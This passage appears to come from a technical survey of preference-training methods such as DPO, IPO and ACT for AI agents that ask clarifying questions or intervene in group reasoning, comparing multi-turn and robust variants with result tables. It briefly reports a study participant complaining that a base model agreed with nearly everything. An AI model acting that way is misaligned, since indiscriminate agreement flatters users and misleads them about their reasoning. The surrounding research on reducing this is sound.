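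They also prove that collaborators trained with DPO or IPO are generally suboptimal, unless interventions have trivial influence or the reward fully captures that influence. But here the collaborator speaks after hearing the intervention, and its reply enters the conversation unchanged. The intervention is an input to the collaborator's decision, so the result about modified actions does not directly apply.

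To test the method, Nath and Krishnaswamy ran 100 dialogues of 15 turns in each task, with GPT-4o as the intervention agent. The trained collaborators were again versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Weights Task score multiplies the number of agreed statements, out of a possible 37, by the share that are correct.

| Collaborator's training | Weights Task score | DeliData partial credit | New kinds of solution in DeliData |
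|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.97 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 0.81 | 2.94 |
| IPO | 7.64 | 0.78 | 2.87 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 0.82 | 2.80 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 | 3.35 |

ICR also scored highest when collaborators could not talk and had to choose from a fixed set of stances or statements. In the Weights Task it scored 10.87, against 7.81 for PPO and 7.60 for DPO. The comparison with PPO is the most informative because ICR is PPO with one more penalty. DPO differs from ICR in more ways, since it learns from recorded pairs while ICR learns from its own replies. On DeliData, ICR's lead over PPO was 0.07, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference.

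Nath and Krishnaswamy call the last column common ground gain, but it counts the kinds of solution that came up during the conversation beyond those proposed at the start. A group could therefore score well by considering many answers and agreeing on none. The Weights Task score is better evidence of agreement, and ICR's lead there is large, even though training included no reward for agreement. That reward was left out because rewarding consensus had often made collaborators less accurate in preliminary experiments.

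None of this directly tests resistance to bad advice. The intervention agent was always GPT-4o with the same prompt, and GPT-4o had also produced the conversations used for training. A direct test would mix helpful suggestions with deliberately misleading ones and record how often the collaborator accepted each kind.

### From simulated groups to people

ICR could improve an AI system that works in a group, but developers can't add a penalty to the reasoning of a human collaborator such as Ben. An agent for human groups therefore has to work with people as they are. Both experiments used language models for every participant, and simulated people can be poor substitutes for real ones, as the overly agreeable DeepSeek groups showed. Telling GPT-4o-mini to fake agreement changes how the simulated participant behaves, but doesn't necessarily make it more realistic.

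Nath and Krishnaswamy leave interventions by people to future work. Nath and colleagues describe studies with human participants as the next logical step, and suggest repeating the card and block tasks with an intervention agent connected to a system that tracks common ground in real time. Researchers would need to ask participants privately what they believe before and after each intervention. If Ben says "good point" but still plans to turn over the 4 card, someone reading only the transcript would think he had been persuaded.

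## Does training on how a conversation turns out help?

A written description of Ben's beliefs can only restate evidence already in the transcript, whereas asking him a question may bring out new evidence. But annotators normally compare two replies before anyone has answered, so they don't credit a question for the evidence its answer would provide. Several research groups have therefore kept preference learning but compare the turns that follow a reply, or whole conversations, instead of single replies.

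### One ambiguous question, two labels

Suppose five people ask a chatbot how long a football match lasts. Three mean association football, which lasts 90 minutes, and two mean American football, which has 60 minutes of playing time. The chatbot can guess "90 minutes" or ask which sport they mean. If each person votes for the reply they prefer, the guess wins by three votes to two, because those who mean association football see a complete and correct answer next to a reply with no answer.

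If the conversations continue and the chatbot answers correctly once it knows the sport, the question satisfies all five people while the guess still satisfies three, so the label is reversed.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, make this argument with a different question about football. They score a clarifying question $q$ by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected:

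$$s(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer user $i$ expects, $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer after that user's clarification, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A guess's score is the share of users it satisfies immediately. Ties between guessing and asking go to the guess, to discourage unnecessary questions.

This label depends on how well the model can use a clarification. If the chatbot gave the right answer only half the time after learning the sport, the question would score 0.5 on average, and the guess would again score higher, at 0.6.

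### New labels, same loss

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 had more than one reasonable answer. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further with DPO on pairs of questions the models had written. The DPO versions differed only in the ranking of these questions. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Another used the probability of the expected answer after the clarification, and the third used $s(q)$. The table gives the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and expected answers.

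| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to answer immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned to ask first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, probability of the expected answer | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| DPO, share of users satisfied | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last three rows all use DPO, so the 4 to 6 point difference between the single-turn labels and the best future-turn labels comes from the labels alone. Some of that gain may come from using labels made for this task, because the single-turn reward model was a general one. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model trained with DPO can learn to ask useful questions when its training data reward them.

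The models learned less about when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering scored only 24.3. Its choices matched people's judgements about which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same proportion of direct answers. An intervention agent with this weakness would interrupt groups that did not need it.

### Contrasting asking with answering

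*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) focuses on whether a model should ask a clarifying question or answer directly. Its method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts with pairs containing one reply of each kind. The preferred reply comes from a recorded conversation, and Google's Gemini Ultra writes the other.

During training, the current model writes its own reply to each prompt. If it asks a question when it should answer, or answers when it should ask, the reply becomes the rejected example in the pair. If the model chose correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if that answer is good and the rejected example if it is bad. Chen and colleagues then apply the ordinary DPO loss.

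The remedy therefore uses DPO, and the baseline it beats is also DPO. In the baseline, as is common, the preferred reply comes from a stronger model and the rejected reply from a weaker one, whether or not either asks a question. The next table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text, after training on only 50 conversations. Macro F1 weights performance on asking and on answering equally, however rarely a question is needed.

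| Training | Choosing whether to ask (macro F1) | Answers after the model's own questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on recorded replies | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO, stronger against weaker model | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO, asking against answering | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| The same pairs, updated with the model's own replies | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT, with simulated continuations | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Changing only the preference pairs raised DPO's score for choosing whether to ask a question by 15 points. Adding the model's own replies added nearly 7 more, but simulating the rest of the conversation added less than 1. The simulation helped more with what happened after a question, adding 7 points. It seems that a model can learn when to ask from single replies but benefits from practice in using the answers.

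Sparse data seem to explain much of the baseline's difficulty. With 250 conversations, it scored 87.7 for choosing whether to ask, against 89.6 for ACT. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories and other passages, the baseline made the right choice 88.0% of the time after 250 conversations, compared with 86.2% for ACT, but its macro F1 was only 46.8. A model that never asked anything would get almost exactly those scores if 12% of the questions needed clarifying. ACT's macro F1 was only slightly better, at 53.3.

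Adding more conversations can also help more than improving the training objective. On a third task, writing database queries, ACT trained on 250 conversations produced a correct result 52.3% of the time, while plain fine-tuning on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63.1%.

### Losing track of the answers

Using a clarification well is hard. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions that models could normally follow and split each into pieces. For example, a simulated user may first ask how long a boy will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveal over later turns that the boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

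All 15 models in the experiment did worse when the information arrived in pieces over several messages, with an average drop of 39% across six tasks. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting up the information did not by itself explain the drop. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. The score near the top of each set of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on those assumptions after the user had supplied the facts.

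OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before replying, had the same trouble. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Their training also varied widely, so the result isn't evidence about DPO in particular. But it means an agent could ask Ben exactly the right question and still act on its first guess about why he chose the 4.

Reminders helped somewhat. When the simulated user repeated all earlier information at every turn, GPT-4o-mini's average score on four tasks rose from 50.4 to 61.8 and GPT-4o's from 59.1 to 65.3, but both models scored above 84 when they received all the information at once. A running summary of what each player has said might therefore help an intervention agent, even if the summary contains nothing new.

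Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. The high scores on the combined instructions fit their view, although a model that misunderstands its users will also be unreliable.

### Rewarding the next few turns

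Training can cover more of the conversation than a single clarification. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating what follows it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j,\ m_j,\ f \mid g)\big]$$

The reply is $m_j$, the conversation before it is $h_j$, and the user's goal is $g$. The average is over simulated continuations $f$. $R^*$ scores the whole exchange by adding task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, then subtracting a penalty for length. For each reply, Wu and colleagues simulated three continuations of two turns each.

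In one example of a label changing, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, but it also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness scored the code higher because it looked more complete. The question scored much higher when the simulated continuations were taken into account, because the user's answers led to a correct function.

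Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with this score and tested them with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They trained the offline DPO version on a fixed set of pairs, then continued training it with fresh replies to produce the online DPO version. The document score, BLEU, measures how much wording the finished document shares with a target article.

| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes its tests | Correct maths answers |
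|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Base model prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the best replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

DPO is again part of the solution. PPO did better on documents and code, while DPO did better on maths, so neither is clearly better at optimising this reward. The reported 18.5% average improvement in task performance is relative to the prompted model and sounds larger than it is. The largest component, a 32% improvement in maths, amounts to eight more correct answers out of 200.

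The table contains no model trained with DPO on single-turn preferences. In the nearest comparison, a test on document writing, rewards for the immediate reply did less well than rewards for simulated future turns. This supports considering future turns, but only for one task.

Wu and colleagues also tested the coding-trained online DPO model on Abg-CoQA, without further training. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the base model, but also on 27.7% of clear questions, up from 9.6%. The trained model's accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of question, was 62.6%, compared with 53.3% for the base model.

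Because the data are skewed, however, the trained model does worse overall. The reported F1 scores imply that only about 12% of the questions were ambiguous. At that rate, the trained model makes the right choice 70% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the base model. For every 100 questions, training adds about 4 useful requests for clarification and 16 unnecessary ones. This is worthwhile only if missing an ambiguity does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as asking an unnecessary question. A wrong assumption about the cards may well be that harmful, but a group that is interrupted too often may stop listening.

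### What people thought of it

*CollabLLM* includes a test with people, unlike most work in this area. Wu and colleagues asked 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an assistant over at least eight turns. Each person worked with the base model, the prompted model or a CollabLLM model, without knowing which.

Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the base model. They spent 15.6% less time than with the prompted model, which some said kept asking the same things. Among CollabLLM users, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the base model. One participant complained that the base model had agreed with nearly everything. Another praised CollabLLM for prompting ideas they had never considered, which is close to what a friction intervention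 should do.

The study shows that benefits learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. It does not isolate the effect of looking ahead, because no participant used a model trained on single-turn preferences. Participants also judged their own documents and worked alone on a task without a correct answer. The card puzzle does have a correct answer, and a group can be very happy with an assistant and still wrongly choose the 4.

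### Comparing whole conversations

Annotators could compare finished conversations instead of scoring replies. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that people can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing the user's reaction and what the model does next. In their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimisation (MTPO), the current model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a separate preference model estimates which is better. Training then favours replies that tend to lead to better conversations than the model's usual ones, with a KL penalty at every turn.

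The main test was a simulated lesson in which a teacher has to discover how a student likes to learn. Lang and colleagues used small T5 models for both roles, and language models to supply and judge the preferences. They compared MTPO with RLHF trained on two kinds of single-turn label. The judge produced the first kind by estimating each reply's effect on the conversation. The researchers produced the second by continuing the conversation after each reply and comparing the results, much as Zhang and colleagues did.

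The best version of MTPO beat these two baselines in 64.6% and 63.4% of comparisons. Surprisingly, training on labels from continued conversations gave no advantage over training on ordinary single-turn labels, winning 48.5% of comparisons. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels become biased as training changes the model, because a question that deserved its label when the old model continued the conversation may not deserve it when the new model does. Offline DPO on simulated futures faces the same risk, since it never updates its labels.

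RLHF trained on whole conversations also beat RLHF trained on single turns, by 82.0% to 18.0% with the 3-billion-parameter models and Gemini Ultra as judge. With the smaller models, it was preferred only 54.8% of the time. None of these experiments used DPO, either as a baseline or as the optimiser, so they support using feedback on whole conversations but don't show how well DPO would perform with it.

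In principle, DPO can learn from such feedback. For a conversation in which the model speaks $H$ times, the log-ratio that defines the implicit reward is a sum over the model's turns:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{conversation})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{conversation})} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x_h)}$$

The users' words drop out of the calculation because their probability, given the conversation so far, is the same whichever model generates the agent's remarks. This makes the calculation easy, but it also makes the assignment of credit imprecise. If Ben suddenly remembers the puzzle from a psychology course, his group's conversation will look better than another group's, and DPO would then reinforce everything the agent said in it, including the useless remarks.

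### When the simulated user is wrong

A simulated user needs a goal or belief before it can react. Zhang and colleagues' users have an expected answer, and Wu and colleagues' users have a target document or problem. These simulations can show whether a question would help a person with a given aim, but not what Ben actually believes, because the researcher has to supply that belief.

A simulated user with too much information can also be unrealistically helpful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, asking a clarifying question first improved Llama 3's results even on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. They conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the original question is unambiguous. Another explanation is that GPT-4, which played the user, had already seen the answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but GPT-4 could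 still have hinted at it. Real users usually couldn't give such hints, because people tend to ask factual questions when they don't know the answer.

Misjudging how common each belief is can reverse a label. Suppose people who want the 4 card either read the rule backwards or are trying to confirm it. The invented numbers below are the chances that each question leads them to drop the card.

| Question to Ben | Reads the rule backwards | Looks for confirmation | Simulated users (80% backwards) | Real users (30% backwards) |
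|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must an even number have anything behind it? | 90% | 20% | 76% | 41% |
| What could be there that would prove the rule false? | 40% | 80% | 48% | 68% |

The simulation ranks the question about even numbers higher, but real groups would benefit more from the question about proving the rule false. Running more simulations would only make the wrong label look more certain, and the DPO loss would keep widening the margin in its favour. If simulated players also give in too easily, as they did when language models replayed the DeliData discussions, almost any question will seem to work.

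Zhang and colleagues used different models to play the user in training and in testing, so that their systems could not simply adapt to one simulator. Wu and colleagues told their simulated user to be vague, make spelling mistakes and sometimes give wrong information. These instructions make the conversation look more human, but they don't establish which false beliefs people hold or how stubbornly they hold them.

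### Keeping an explicit estimate of what partners think

An agent can also estimate its partners' intentions while it works instead of relying on what training has taught it about typical users. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, built such an agent for a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which players share the work of a kitchen. The agent keeps a probability for every possible division of tasks, $a$, and updates it from what its partner does and says:

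$$P(a \mid \text{history}) \propto P(a)\prod_{t} P(\text{actions}_t \mid \text{state}_t,\, a)\; P(\text{words}_t \mid a)$$

A language model estimates how likely the partner's words would be under each division of tasks. The agent speaks when its uncertainty, measured by entropy, reaches 70% of the maximum.

The same arithmetic could apply to Ben. Suppose he is equally likely to have read the rule backwards, to be looking for confirmation, or to mean "the 4 as well". Entropy is then at its maximum, so the agent asks. If his answer is eight times as likely under the second explanation as under either of the others, the probabilities become 10%, 80% and 10%. Entropy falls to 58% of the maximum, and the agent stops asking.

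When both players could see the whole kitchen, the talking agent did about as well as a silent version. When each could see only part of it, the silent version took 58.5% longer on average than the talking one. Talking therefore helped when actions alone did not reveal enough, which is also the situation in the card puzzle. A plain language-model agent finished none of the tasks. Groholski and colleagues ran each condition only six times, with no human players and no agent trained with DPO, so the experiment supports keeping explicit estimates but doesn't show whether they work better than preference training.

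Transferring the method to group reasoning would require two changes. First, a kitchen has a short list of possible jobs, but for a puzzle the designer would have to list in advance the ways people can misunderstand it. If the list omits "both players think the 7 is irrelevant", nothing Ana or Ben says can raise the probability of that belief. Second, the rule for speaking would have to change. The kitchen agent can get on with the cooking once it knows what its partner is doing, but an intervention agent has reason to speak once it is 80% sure Ben is looking for confirmation.

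## Which general remedies for distribution shift have been tested?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An intervention agent would face several kinds at once, because new groups would phrase things differently, make different mistakes and want different amounts of help. Researchers have proposed general changes to DPO to handle such shifts, and most of these changes need no simulated partner. The studies below tested them on single-turn chat, opinion questions or short texts labelled by emotion, but not on collaborative dialogue. On the friction data, Nath and colleagues tried only IPO and FAAF as replacements for DPO's loss.

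### Fresh answers

DPO receives no feedback on replies that nobody compared, even if training makes them more likely. Online and iterative DPO address this by collecting new comparisons as the model changes, with the same loss. In each round, the current model becomes the reference model and writes new replies, a judge ranks them, and DPO trains on the rankings. "Iterative" usually refers to a few large rounds and "online" to more frequent updates.

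Kim and colleagues tried two such rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with ranked answers from many language models. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. A reward model then compared these with the original preferred answer, and the best of the 17 became the new preferred answer.

The same reward model scored the answers, and a model won a comparison when its best answer out of eight scored higher than its rival's. After one round the model beat ordinary DPO on 52.7% of prompts, and after two rounds on 58.6%. The two-round model also won 54.1% of comparisons with a model trained for two rounds on the old answers, so some of the gain came from the new answers and not just from longer training.

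The improvement did not carry over to other tests. Accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 76.2% after ordinary DPO to 68.6% after the second round, and accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 80.5% to 77.0%. Kim and colleagues see no consistent sign that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model, but a loss of more than 7 points on instruction-following is substantial. The test that did show an improvement is also weak evidence about distribution shift, because the prompts they call out-of-distribution are UltraFeedback's own validation set.

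Their guarantee is that online DPO converges to the correct answer as long as the sampling gives every possible answer some probability. It is for a much simpler problem, in which each answer is a single number and the correct number is a linear function of the prompt.

That condition matters for Ana and Ben. If one in 100 of the model's replies includes a question about the 7, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing the question. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is under 2%. The judge must also recognise that the question is useful, which is difficult when neither player has mentioned the 7. Scoring sixteen answers per prompt takes little work with a reward model, but much more if the judge has to find out what each group believes.

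### Pessimism where data are thin

A second approach keeps the recorded pairs and makes the model cautious about answers they barely cover. The theory measures coverage with a quantity called concentrability. For a policy $\pi$ and a sampling distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, it is

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

Concentrability is large when the policy often gives answers that the data rarely contain. Suppose 49.5% of the recorded replies are questions about the 4, 49.5% are announcements of the solution, and 1% are questions about the 7. A policy that always asks about the 4 has a concentrability of about 2, while one that always asks about the 7 has a concentrability of 100.

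In the known guarantees, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to concentrability. For DPO, the relevant concentrability is the highest among all the policies the model could learn. Here that is 100, even if asking about the 4 is best, because a few misleading labels could make DPO favour the rare reply. A method with a single-policy guarantee needs good coverage only of its target policy, so the figure falls to 2.

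But if the group needs the question about the 7, the figure is 100 under either guarantee. If no recorded reply mentions the 7, the figure is infinite and neither guarantee applies. Pessimism can help a model avoid bad unfamiliar replies, but it can't help the model find good ones.

Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves a single-policy guarantee by adding a second penalty on drift. The implicit reward becomes

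$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

If an answer becomes 100 times as likely, the logarithm rises by 4.6 but the new term rises by 99. The model can therefore fit a strong preference without making an answer enormously more likely. The guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the recorded answers. That assumption fails for the friction data, because GPT-4o wrote the interventions.

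*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that does not assume the data distribution is known. PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the language model on each, using a loss that demands a slightly narrower margin than DPO's. To answer a prompt, it gives each possible reply the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to it, after correcting for differences between the models, and rescales these probabilities to add up to one.

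Ignoring the correction, suppose three models give these probabilities:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the 4 | 65% | 35% | 70% | 56.7% | 63.6% |
| Announced solution | 30% | 15% | 25% | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| A reply that nobody compared | 5% | 50% | 5% | 20.0% | 9.1% |

The second model has raised the uncompared reply to 50%, but the other two have not, so PEPO rarely uses it.

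Barla and colleagues trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared them with their starting models on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's win rate levelled off instead, provided it used at least two or three subsets. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select its best version, so early stopping is not a fully dependable remedy for DPO's growing margins.

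PEPO also beat two other pessimistic methods, each measured at its best point in training:

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO plus fine-tuning on preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These gains do not confirm PEPO's theorem, which covers a finite list of prompts and answers with a separate probability for each. The theorem also requires far more models than Barla and colleagues used. The required number is $L = \lceil \tfrac{7}{2}\log(|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2/\delta)\rceil$, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of prompts and answers and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. Even one prompt with three possible answers would require 19 models at $\delta = 0.05$.

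Splitting the data is also a problem when the important examples are scarce. If five labels from conflicted groups go at random to three models, there is a 38% chance that at least one model receives none. That model might give "ask why" a low probability, which PEPO would then use. Barla and colleagues found that too many subsets made two of their models worse, because each add-on learned from too little data.

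PEPO's add-ons can be trained in parallel, so training is quick, but generating answers is slower than with DPO. The exact procedure drafts a reply and may reject it, and it takes longest when the models disagree. A faster approximation works one token at a time but has a somewhat lower win rate. PEPO also doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further.

### Weighting the group that does worst

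When the data contain rare examples of a situation, a developer can make them count for more. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, divide the pairs into groups and minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the pairs from group $g$. The groups might be nationalities, company teams or topics. Each prompt includes its group's name or description. During training, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and uses them in the next model update.

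With the 95 comparisons from agreeing groups and the five from conflicted ones, and the conflict marked in the prompt, ordinary DPO gives the agreeing groups 95% of the weight. Suppose the algorithm instead starts with equal weights, and the loss is 0.2 for the agreeing groups and 1.2 for the conflicted ones. With a step size of 0.5, the weights are multiplied on average by $e^{0.1}$ and $e^{0.6}$. After rescaling they are 38% and 62%, so the rare situation now has more influence on training.

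Each of the five minority pairs then counts about 31 times as much as a majority pair, so one careless label among them could seriously harm training. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on the worst group can also lower average performance, and they describe a compromise between worst-group and average performance.

The method fails if the prompt does not distinguish the groups. The model must then learn one preference for both, and worst-group training can only balance their losses:

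| Training, with the conflict hidden | Fitted preference for "carry on" | Loss, agreeing groups | Loss, conflicted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Worst-group weighting | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The worst loss is much lower, but the agent has become indifferent between the two replies. If the reference model gives them equal probability, the agent will now choose at random and be right in 50 conversations out of 100, down from 95.

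Group labels would solve this, but hidden beliefs are not labelled. GPT-4o's descriptions of frictive states could serve as labels for the friction data, but they could miss a mistake that Ana and Ben share. A deployed agent would also need a label for each new group before it could speak.

Ramesh and colleagues report that, in tests on global opinion data, robust training gave better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences between groups than non-robust training. They prove that the training can converge for log-linear policies, which correspond to training only the last layer of a language model. They do not show that the result will suit a group missing from the data.

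### Allowing for several shifts at once

Distributionally robust DPO minimises the highest average loss across all datasets within a chosen distance of the recorded one, so it does not need named groups. WDPO and KLDPO, two methods from 2025, apply this to the dataset as a whole and differ in how they measure distance. Other methods, such as rDPO and Dr.DPO, focus on unreliable labels and pairs.

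Jian and Yang (2026) argue in *TPO* that measuring distribution shift with a single distance mixes up different kinds of change. Their method allows separately for shifts in the mix of groups, in the prompts, and in people's preferences between two given answers.

The group term gives more weight to groups with high losses, but only within a set distance of their original shares. With a limit of 0.1, conflicted groups that make up 5% of the data could get at most 15% of the weight. Ramesh and colleagues' objective has no such limit.

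For the prompt term, the algorithm looks for a small change to the prompt's embedding that increases the loss, then trains on the changed version. This might help a model handle Ben writing "4 for me" instead of "I'd turn the 4", but it cannot supply the reason he left out.

The preference term assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels might be reversed. If $M$ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, the loss for a pair becomes

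$$-\log\sigma(M) + \rho\,\max(M, 0)$$

The second part penalises confidence, so the best margin is finite when $\rho$ is between 0 and one half, and equals $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.05$ it is 2.94, the same margin that DPO learned from labels split 95 to 5. The margin stops growing, as it does with IPO, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the limit still allows odds of 6 trillion to 1. IPO uses a single target, but $\rho$ can differ between groups, so a developer could choose a larger value for a group with only five labels.

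Jian and Yang tested the method on the Emotion dataset, which contains texts labelled by emotion. They sorted the examples into six groups by the similarity of their embeddings. To create shifts, they varied the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the reward that determined which answer was preferred. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters identified the preferred answer. Each cell gives the average, then the figure for the worst group.

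| Training | No shift | Group shift | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9%, 77.8% | 81.8%, 76.2% | 82.6%, 76.4% |
| WDPO | 84.9%, 84.1% | 82.7%, 78.9% | 84.2%, 78.8% |
| TPO, group term only | 84.9%, 77.3% | 83.0%, 76.8% | 82.1%, 76.1% |
| TPO, prompt term only | 85.9%, 83.8% | 82.8%, 80.4% | 84.4%, 79.7% |
| TPO, preference term only | 85.6%, 78.3% | 82.8%, 78.0% | 83.2%, 76.1% |
| TPO, all terms | 87.0%, 85.1% | 84.6%, 81.7% | 85.3%, 79.9% |

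The combined method did best in every column. When the data changed, its average accuracy fell less than DPO's but more than WDPO's. The prompt term appears to have contributed most. Even when only the mix of groups changed, the prompt term raised the worst group's accuracy by about 4 points, while the term designed for that shift raised it by less than 1 point.

Robust training did not always help. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model under all three shifts, DPO averaged 87.4% and WDPO 86.7%, and DPO also scored higher in the worst group. These tests measure ranking, which is a poor guide to the quality of what a model writes.

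Jian and Yang tested general ability on six benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 79.6 on IFEval when trained using TPO with a small $\rho$, compared with 75.4 using DPO. The other five scores differed by 1.2 points or less.

TPO takes more computation to train because each example needs several extra steps to find the harmful change to its prompt. Developers also have to choose how much shift of each kind to allow for. Again for log-linear policies, the trained model is guaranteed to approach the best model for the robust objective with enough data. The bound on the gap between them is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound would take 16 times as many examples from that group. For conflicted groups, those examples are the hardest to collect.

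Sorting examples by embedding requires no labels, but it groups together examples with similar text. Two chats in which Ben asks for the 4 in the same words would tend to end up in the same cluster, even if his reasons differed.

### How much better is the preferred answer?

DPO's training labels record which of two answers is better but not by how much. Adding the size of the difference addresses this fault in the labels and could reduce errors on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

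Reward-model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the language model to reproduce the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers. If $G$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $M$ is again the gap in implicit reward, the loss is $(G - M)^2$. The language model therefore learns small margins for close pairs and larger margins for clear-cut ones.

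Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine the ratings with the ordinary preference label. They add the rating to the reward in the original KL-penalised objective and repeat DPO's derivation, which gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(M - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,G\Big)$$

The constant $\beta_1$ should be small if the ratings are trustworthy and large if they are not. In the earlier example with the question about the 4, the gap in implicit reward was 0.5. Suppose $\beta_1 = \beta$ and we divide GPT-4o's scores by 10, so a difference of 4 points becomes 0.4.

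| Difference in score | DPO loss | Weight in DPO training | Rating-based loss | Weight in rating-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 1 point | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.513 | 0.401 |

Training now pushes harder on the pair with the clearer difference. The distillation loss would instead narrow the margin towards 0.4 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second.

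Viano and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge their answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Rating-based DPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and came second or third in the rest. DPO, IPO and distillation, which use either preferences or ratings but not both, all did less well.

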